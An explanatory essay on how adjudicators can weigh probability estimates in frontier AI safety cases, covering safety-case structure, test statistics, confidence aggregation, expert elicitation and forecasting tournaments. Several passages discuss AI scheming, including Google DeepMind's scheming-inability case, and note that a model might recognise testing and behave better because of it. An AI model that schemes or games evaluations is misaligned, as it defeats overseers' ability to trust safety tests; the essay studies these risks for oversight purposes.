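# How courts and regulators should weigh probability estimates in AI safety cases

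## Safety cases, probabilities and the bodies that judge them

A safety case is a document that argues step by step, from evidence, that people can use a system for a stated purpose without unacceptable danger. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars. Since about 2024, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have written them too. A developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. Someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and then a board or a regulator decides. The case may state or imply a probability of catastrophe. When people disagree about that probability, the dispute goes to an adjudicator, who may be a judge, a juror, a hearing officer or a regulator.

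### What a safety case contains

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top-level claim, typically that the system does not pose unacceptable risk. The arguments break this claim into a hierarchy of smaller claims which, if all true, make it true. Evidence such as test results and expert consultations supports the lowest claims. The scope states which model the case covers, with which safeguards, for which users and for how long. The developer has to explain why the evidence adds up to safety, so good test results alone are not a safety case. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

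Google DeepMind has published an unusually explicit example for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top-level claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The developers argued first that a model would need two things to do such harm: the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. They then argued, using tests on stand-in tasks as evidence, that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on one or the other.

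Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes its first step, that a model would need stealth to cause serious harm. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market within 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, so Google DeepMind's test results could all be accurate and the safety case's conclusion still would not follow.

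The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not establish whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether the company had used the safety case to make any decision. Adjudicators should take these gaps seriously, because a probability is meaningless unless the harm, the period and the setting are specified.

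### Where the practice comes from, and who uses it now

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before that, and for long afterwards in many industries, assurance meant following design rules. Buhl and colleagues say that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a firm that had followed the rules had little reason to look for hazards the rules had missed. A safety case makes the developer responsible for looking for those hazards. The method spread to defence, aerospace and other fields. There is little evidence that it works, though most practitioners believe in it. Critics answer that an adequate case is very hard to write and equally hard to review, so a bad one gives false comfort.

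Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases are prone to "paper safety", their term for a document that rubber-stamps a decision. In the older industries, a case begins with the design and continues until the system is scrapped, whereas AI developers have mostly argued after training that they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test planes didn't crash. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it also applies to any probability in the case, because a low estimate based on finding no bad results is only as reliable as the search for them.

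*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI, defines a safety case in terms of probability. The developer estimates the chance of catastrophe over a deployment window and shows that it falls below a threshold, such as 0.1%. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to argue first that a model is incapable of catastrophe. As models grew stronger, developers would argue that outside controls contain the model, then that it behaves reliably without them, and eventually they would defer to AI advisers that had earned trust. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases a research programme the same year. In February 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) adopted what it called an "assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level, and it allows general release only if a company governance body approves.

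Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps that rule. It applies once a model reaches a "critical capability level", a set of abilities that could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The test is whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", and Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a different name, the Risk Report, for a document that serves much the same purpose. The company publishes one every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and leaves the final decision in most cases to its chief executive and a designated safety officer. Anthropic recommends that all developers make "a strong argument" against each kind of catastrophe, but declines to bind itself to that standard if competitors do not follow. Both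 companies state their tests in words rather than numbers. According to GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and for state laws in California and New York.

A safety case used to be decent evidence that somebody understood the system, because writing one took understanding. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) doubt that this is still true, because developers work under time pressure and AI can now generate coherent-looking documents that nobody properly understands. They also note that frontier developers do not give their customers safety cases for the underlying model. A robot maker that builds on such a model has to argue for the safety of its product without one.

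### What the numbers mean

In an invented example, a developer estimates in its safety case that a year of deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to 50 or more deaths, and states 95% confidence in the argument. An opposing expert puts the chance at 1 in 50. Halting deployment would cost $10 million and remove the risk, while the catastrophe would cost $10 billion. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the catastrophe gives an expected loss of $1 million on the developer's estimate and $200 million on the expert's, so halting appears worth its cost only on the expert's estimate.

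A probability such as 1 in 10,000 may be an observed frequency or a degree of belief. If 3 valves in a batch of 10,000 stuck in their first year, then 3 in 10,000 is an observed frequency, and anyone with the records can check it. But if a geologist gives a particular dam a 1 in 20 chance of failing this decade, she is reporting how strongly the available evidence leads her to expect a failure. She can't be reporting a frequency, because there is only one such dam and one such decade.

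The developer's figure and the expert's are both degrees of belief, because nobody has 10,000 years of deployment records from which to count disasters. Such estimates draw partly on observed frequencies, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses in testing. But someone must also judge how many people will attempt misuse and how closely the tests resemble real use. Google describes its assessments as a mixture of test evidence and "expert-driven estimates of other parameters".

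Experience will not settle the disagreement soon either, because both estimates make a clean record likely. The chance of a first year without catastrophe is 99.99% if the developer is right and 98% if the expert is right. Even on the expert's figure, the chance of ten such years in a row is about 82%, assuming that the risk stays the same and each year is independent of the others.

The 95% is the developer's degree of belief that the argument for the claim holds, whereas the 1 in 10,000 is part of the claim itself and describes the world. Buhl and colleagues separate the two in an illustrative sketch of a safety case. Its objective defines unacceptable risk as a chance of 1 in 10 million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and the developer separately explains how confident it is that each claim is true.

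Confusing the two is an easy mistake with serious consequences. Whatever method produced the 95%, it leaves a 5% chance that the argument fails somewhere, as the outside reviewers thought Google DeepMind's argument did on stealth. If it fails, the developer has offered no figure for the risk, which might still be tiny or might be close to what the opposing expert fears. Because 5% is five hundred times as large as 1 in 10,000, an adjudicator who looks only at the headline probability may miss the larger part of the problem.

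Even with an undisputed estimate, nobody could judge whether the model is safe enough without a threshold for acceptable risk. The developer's 1 in 10,000 would meet the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues offer as an example, but it is a thousand times higher than the threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which concerns a much larger catastrophe.

### Five legal terms

Courts have their own terms for handling contested evidence, which an ordinary lawsuit can illustrate. A shopper slips in a supermarket, breaks a wrist and sues.

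*Admissibility* is whether the court will consider a piece of evidence at all. If the shopper's friend wants to repeat what an unnamed stranger told her about the floor, the judge may refuse to let the jury hear it. *Weight* is how much an admitted piece of evidence counts. A witness who saw the fall from the far end of a long aisle can testify, but the jury can decide that the testimony counts for very little.

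The side with the *burden of proof* must establish a disputed point, and loses if it does not. Here the shopper has the burden, so the shop wins if the evidence leaves the jury with no idea whether it was careless. The *standard of proof* is how strongly the point must be established. In most civil cases, the shopper has to show that carelessness was more likely than not. If the state had prosecuted the manager for a crime, it would have needed proof beyond reasonable doubt. American law also has a standard in between, "clear and convincing evidence".

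The *standard of review* applies when a court re-examines an official body's decision. Suppose a city inspector closed the supermarket because of its floors, and the owner went to court. The judge might ask only whether the inspector had reasonable grounds, and so uphold a closure that the judge would not have ordered.

The standard of proof and the disputed risk are easy to confuse because both are probabilities. Suppose a rule lets an official halt any model whose yearly risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the standard of proof is "more likely than not". The official has to show that the yearly risk probably exceeds 1 in 1,000, not that a catastrophe will probably happen. The case for halting the model can therefore succeed even when a catastrophe is very improbable.

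### Four places where the figure turns up

The same two estimates, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, can lead to opposite results depending on who decides and who has the burden of proof.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, developers estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, either in numbers or in words such as "unlikely". They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for things like weak testing, and send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification before the model goes on the market. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. This process is closer to an audit by a regulator than to a licence, because the developer makes the first determination itself. But the developer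 still has to justify going ahead, and it has not done so if an official with the power to refuse cannot tell which of the two estimates is closer to the truth.

An emergency order shifts the burden of proof to the regulator. The clearest model is an American bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is not law. LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as introduced on 23 July and referred to committee. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is close to the invented example, covering a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent risk of that kind. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary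 made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. In the invented example, the regulator would therefore have to justify the 1 in 50 estimate, and an adjudicator left in doubt should find for the developer.

The third setting is court, where whoever loses before an official may challenge the decision. Under the bill, a developer would challenge an emergency order in the federal district court in Washington. Judges in such cases usually ask whether the official had an adequate basis for choosing between the experts, rather than making that choice themselves. How closely they look depends on the standard of review. A Secretary who relied on the 1 in 50 estimate might therefore win even if the judges found the 1 in 10,000 estimate more convincing.

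The last setting is a lawsuit between the developer and the people at risk, where the use of the estimate depends on whether the harm has happened yet. Before any harm, a claimant would ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, and would ordinarily have to prove the danger with little more than the expert's estimate. After a catastrophe, bereaved families would sue for compensation, and the earlier probability of the deaths would matter only for judging the developer's care: what the company knew, what it did about the 1 in 50 figure if it had heard it, and whether going ahead was reasonable. Either side may use the safety case as evidence, since it shows both that the developer took the danger seriously and that it had foreseen it. The families would also have to prove that the model contributed to the deaths, and a forecast made before release would not help either side much with that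 question.

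## How the probability in a safety case is produced

A developer has no past cases to count when a type of catastrophe has never happened, so it has to calculate a figure such as 1 in 10,000 from other estimates. Suppose the developer in the invented example expects ten serious attempts a year to misuse its model for mass harm. It expects 1 in 100 attempts to get past the safeguards, and 1 in 1,000 of those to kill 50 or more people. Multiplying the three figures gives 1 in 10,000. The opposing expert expects twenty attempts a year, with 1 in 10 getting past the safeguards and 1 in 100 of those killing 50 or more people, which gives 1 in 50. The two differ by a factor of two on the number of attempts and by a factor of ten on each of the other inputs, so their final estimates differ by a factor of 200.

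Engineers call this kind of calculation probabilistic risk assessment. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method is hard to apply to AI. An assessor of a power grid can diagram the generators, lines and breakers, find out how often each one fails, and combine the rates. But a neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and a model can fail in ways the assessor did not anticipate. The paper therefore asks assessors to place each likelihood in a broad band, such as a factor of ten, and to write down the evidence and assumptions behind it. In the example, the written assumptions would show that the two sides disagree mostly about safeguards and lethality,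 and hardly at all about the number of attackers, though the bands would not settle the dispute.

Multiplying probabilities can also go wrong when failures have a common cause. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another 20%, both fail 2% of the time only if the failures are independent. If the trick that beats the first safeguard also beats the second, the figure could be as high as 10%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the range from 0 to 10% unless the developer can show that the failures are independent.

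### What a clean test run can show

Tests bear most directly on the safeguards. Testers send the model dangerous requests and count how often it gives harmful help. The count may well be zero, but the true rate could still be higher.

Call the true failure rate p. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

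(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI safety tests. A bound of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean trials, 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995, and 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956.

The 95% describes the test. If the true rate were above the bound, at least 19 in 20 runs of the test would turn up a failure. The 95% is not the probability that this model's rate lies below the bound, which also depends on what people knew beforehand. The bound is also not a best estimate of the rate. *R-BED* states that "a bound is not a measurement", and after 300 clean trials the true rate might be 1 in 150 or 1 in a million.

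Thirty thousand prompts without a failure support a claim about the failure rate per prompt, but the developer's 1 in 10,000 is the risk of catastrophe per year. A service that receives a million dangerous requests a year and fails on 1 in 10,000 of them will fail about a hundred times a year. To test the yearly figure directly, the developer would need 30,000 years of deployment without a catastrophe. Test results can therefore support one input to the calculation, such as the 1 in 100 for safeguards, but not the whole calculation.

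Public test sets are far too small to estimate the rates of rare harms. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of about 1 in 174 on the failure rate. Such a score is good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would get a perfect score only 0.5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would get one 95% of the time.

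Even these figures assume that the trials are independent, which is rarely true. Test writers produce many prompts from one template, and such prompts tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. By this rough correction, 30,000 prompts are equivalent to about 8,800 independent ones, and the bound loosens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

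Published results often leave out the data readers need to make the correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, listed four harmful cases among 328 prompts. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report did not give the number of harmful responses. So nobody outside the company can work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

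A test also has to resemble real use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This is limited evidence about attackers, who are the main worry, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with. If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves better because of it, more trials of the same kind don't help. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which works out similar certificates for AI agents that carry out long tasks, says that they hold only under assumptions "that audits do not test".

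Skilled attackers can produce much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, about the same reduction as 4,400 benchmark prompts would give at the failure rates Kaur uses for comparison. All the team's prompts together count as one trial because each builds on the last. The developer must also have measured the 90% rate on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur reports that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rate, so an adjudicator would do well to ask for it.

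*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems using upper bounds on their failure rates. First, a regulator publicly sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which the system must meet it. Then a tester samples the system under those conditions and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is below the limit. The proposal follows the example of aviation, where a critical function may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The paper rightly says that the first step is a value judgement that engineers cannot make for society, and notes that no major jurisdiction has made it for AI.

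The second step is far from working for frontier models. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a car's emergency braking camera, which faces glare, scratched lenses and electrical noise. Their method measures random disturbances and leaves out deliberate attacks. It also requires the system's scores to follow a bell curve, which language models' scores often don't when testers add typing errors to a sentence. The method uses a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the error in its estimate, and reducing that error to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than two billion billion sampled inputs.

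### Adding up confidence in an argument

A safety case has to combine tests and expert estimates into an argument, and the developer's 95% is supposed to measure how strong that argument is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate such a figure in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method developed by the safety researchers Bloomfield and Rushby, to part of a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

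The chosen part of the safety case is the claim that the company would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five more days, and the company would take the model offline within one day after that. Each smaller claim is paired with an assumption about its evidence, which makes six components, and a seventh links the three claims to the conclusion.

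The "product" method multiplies the probabilities of all seven components, treating them as independent. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with made-up values: 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 for the three claims, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for their assumptions, and 0.8 for the link. The product is about 0.17, so the argument probably fails even though each component looks more likely than not to hold.

The "sum of doubts" method adds up the chances that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. In the same example, the doubts are 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 1.5. The result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. They list independence between components as an assumption, but the method gives a minimum level of confidence even without it, because the chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

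Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from an overall probability of 95%. If all seven components have the same probability, the product method requires the seventh root of 0.95, or 99.27%, for each. The sum of doubts method divides 5% of doubt among the seven, so each needs 99.29%. These seven components are only a small fragment of a safety case. By the same arithmetic, an argument with a hundred components would need about 99.95% for each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such confidence, especially in a claim about the future. For example, no test can establish to within 1% the probability that executives would switch off their own product within a day, at great cost.

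A developer that states 95% confidence in a whole safety case either claims to be nearly certain of almost every step, has several separate arguments for the same conclusion, or has not combined the uncertainty in the steps. An adjudicator can ask the developer which of these is true.

Under these methods, every extra step lowers the resulting probability, so a developer that spells out its assumptions scores worse than one that leaves them unstated. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to compensate by adjusting the figures by hand, which Barrett and colleagues call "ad-hoc and subjective". The product method can also give too low a probability when several claims depend on the same budget and staff, because those claims tend to hold or fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these calculations mainly for less critical systems.

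A claim's high probability may also owe little to the evidence. If people already thought a claim 90% likely and a test moves them to 91%, the test has added almost no support. Assurance 2.0 therefore has assessors compare the probability before and after the evidence. Barrett and colleagues report such a comparison for Google DeepMind's scheming argument in their 2026 work on understanding in safety decisions. The stand-in tests only weakly confirmed that the model lacked the stealth and situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

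Someone still has to supply the probabilities at the bottom of the tree. The usual tool is the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them 40 professional roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less from round to round.

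To check the panel, Barrett and colleagues gave it 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters. They then asked it about eight possible flaws in the cyber template. It gave each of seven flaws a 62% to 73% chance of being real, and gave the eighth, that models scheme to get round their training, a 19% chance. When they repeated the exercise ten times, the answers barely changed.

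Stable answers are easier to audit, but they may not be accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people, just as 50 prompts from one template provide weaker evidence than 50 separate ones. Performance on general forecasting questions is also little evidence of skill in judging an AI company's future conduct. The narrow range of answers across seven quite different flaws could easily reflect the model's tendency to give similar answers.

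*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared answers from nine cybersecurity experts with answers from panels of language models to similar questions. The models gave probabilities close to the experts', but for quantities such as the number of attackers, they often estimated a much smaller effect from AI, which lowered the total risk, and expressed less uncertainty. This suggests that a developer who replaced human experts with simulated ones would get a lower risk estimate with less uncertainty around it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, still treats simulated experts as a possible replacement for or supplement to human experts, provided that they go through the same structured process.

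### When the argument itself is wrong

Even if the developer's 95% is honest and accurate, the safety case gives no figure for the risk in the other 5% of cases. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to take that 5% into account. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving the probability on condition that the calculation is sound. The full probability is:

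(risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

If the yearly risk in the running example is 1 in 100 when the argument is wrong, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the developer's headline figure, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. If better safeguards on paper cut the headline figure to 1 in a million, the total would only fall to about 5 in 10,000.

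The guess about what happens if the argument fails matters far more, though it appears nowhere in the safety case. Replacing 1 in 100 with the opposing expert's 1 in 50 raises the total to about 11 in 10,000. The expected loss rises from about $6 million to about $11 million, which makes halting deployment worth its $10 million cost.

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful arguments fail. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

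Their main case is a particle collider in New York that some people feared could create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. A calculation put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument behind it had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however high the risk. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers, Tegmark and Bostrom, noticed this. Their corrected figure was even lower, below one in a trillion, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

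An unknown flaw could mean that the risk is either higher or lower than the estimate, but Ord and colleagues argue that an extremely low estimate has almost no room to fall and plenty to rise. Allowing for flaws changes high estimates much less. If the opposing expert's 2% estimate rested on an argument with a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case were only 1 in 10,000, the overall risk would still be about 1.4%.

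A safety case can pass even though every argument has some chance of being wrong. Adding a second argument makes the case less likely to fail, provided it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Two arguments that each have a 10% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, have only a 1% chance of both failing. A later safety analysis, for the Large Hadron Collider, used three lines of argument this way, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed.

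Legal scholarship has taken up this point. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Mangano, who co-wrote the Geneva analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a 1. Such a figure is informative about the theory but tells us very little about the risk, because a mistake somewhere in the analysis is far more likely. The formula doesn't give the probability of a mistake, or how great the danger would be if the argument failed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of the second figure, so it has to come from somebody's judgement.

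### Asking experts

Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for getting probabilities from experts while limiting common errors, such as overconfidence and deference to the most senior person. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a variant of the Delphi method called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in which experts discuss their first estimates as a group before revising them. For each quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less likely to settle on a narrow range around their first idea.

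In the running example, a facilitator would ask experts for the number of attacks, the share that gets past the safeguards and the lethality of those that do, then calculate the final figure from their answers. Splitting the question up this way does not make experts agree. The nine cybersecurity experts varied greatly in how sure they were of their own estimates, and they disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities.

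These procedures often give every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised an alternative that weights experts by how well they first answer a set of "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that the true answer should have a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure it should have an even chance of falling below, and a high figure it should have a 5% chance of exceeding. With 20 seed questions, about 18 of the true answers should fall between a well-calibrated expert's low and high figures, and an expert with only 8 in that range is badly overconfident.

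Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being tested. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could include every correct answer by giving very wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off, and uses the results to weight the average of the experts' estimates. If the developer's estimate received 90% of the weight and the opposing expert's 10%, the combined risk would be about 0.2%, compared with 1.8% if the weights were reversed.

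The weights are useful to an adjudicator because they depend on the experts' performance, not on their titles or their confidence on the witness stand. But good seed questions are hard to find. An analyst could ask how many attacks of some kind occurred last year, or how a new model scored on a test not yet made public. Good answers would show that an expert knows the field, but not that the expert can judge the chance of something that has never happened.

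Without seed questions, somebody has to choose a rule for pooling the estimates. The arithmetic mean of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50 is about 1%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.14%. An official who may act only above 0.5% could therefore act if the estimates were pooled by the arithmetic mean, but not by the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the two experts is right and nobody can tell which. Each then has a 50% chance of being right, and the average follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The higher estimate dominates the mean, which would still be about 1% if the developer had said 1 in a billion. The geometric mean treats the two estimates as wrong by the same factor in opposite directions, and falls midway between them in orders of magnitude. Very low estimates reduce it sharply, and a single estimate of zero makes it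 zero regardless of the others.

A refined version of the geometric mean, called logarithmic pooling, also gives about 0.14% here. It has the mathematical advantage of giving the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. These differences don't make any one rule correct for every purpose. An adjudicator needs to know which rule produced the combined estimate, and a safety case should always report the separate estimates with it.

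### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to elicit probabilities of AI catastrophe ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 169 forecasters worked through four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting near-term events.

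*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. Few forecasters changed their minds during months of argument, although they could earn money for persuading others.

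The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, to find out why. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. The gap in the running example is similar.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. It also found that language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had predicted, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most.

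So the group that gave the lower risk of extinction also had the weaker record of forecasting AI progress. That is a reason to be wary of its 0.38% estimate, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate is, because a person can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger. The figures are best treated as a record of opinion in 2022. Anyone offering them as evidence about a model released today would need to explain why opinions formed before ChatGPT still deserve weight.

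### Are such forecasts fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think no estimate of existential risk from AI is fit for policy. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic of a probability. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does, but nothing in the past resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them to large ones. There is no equivalent for AI. The third is personal judgement, which people will trust only if the forecaster has a good record.

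Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good track record doesn't show that their estimates of very rare events are reliable, because scoring rules barely penalize errors about such events. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1% and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 in 100. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

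They also suspect that the estimates run high. People who fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and some scoring rules heavily penalize forecasters for calling an event impossible if it then happens. Deliberate distortion is a separate problem. Finally, they argue that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation than "experts feel it is about 3%".

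Defenders of such estimates reply that the alternative is no better. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either. When people have to make a choice, and doing nothing is one of the options, rough and disputed expert probabilities may be all they have. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a related objection, asking how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk if that risk is so uncertain.

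They answer the charge of one-sidedness by saying that the burden of proof lies on those who want to restrict freedom, so high estimates deserve more scrutiny than low ones. But where a developer must justify a release, as under the European code, the same argument counts against the developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000. That estimate also lacks a reference class, a theory and a track record, and a few years without catastrophe would not confirm it.

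The critique is also weaker for smaller, more familiar harms. Narayanan and Kapoor write about extinction, whereas the running example concerns 50 deaths. Cyberattacks, industrial accidents and attempted poisonings have happened often enough to give some guide to how many people try and how many succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's performance on realistic tasks, and they ask forecasters to publish their process and evidence. An adjudicator could make that last request a rule, giving weight to a number only if the other side can check its parts.

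### Belief and plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. An expert who has studied a coin for years and one who has never seen it may both give a 50% chance of heads. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends distinguishing these cases with Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical framework that is decades old.

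Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. A third of the sides you have seen have stars, so 1/3 is a reasonable probability for a star on the next roll. But you have firm evidence for a star on only one of the six sides, so your "Belief" is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance. If you looked at every side, all three numbers would be the same.

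Lohn splits an expert's view of a possible catastrophe into three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. Belief is the first number, and Plausibility is the first plus the third. The ordinary probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so it leaves ignorance out. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, a well-informed view that the catastrophe is fairly unlikely, or might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which is knowing almost nothing. Two groups whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same Belief and disagree only about how strong the evidence against a catastrophe is.

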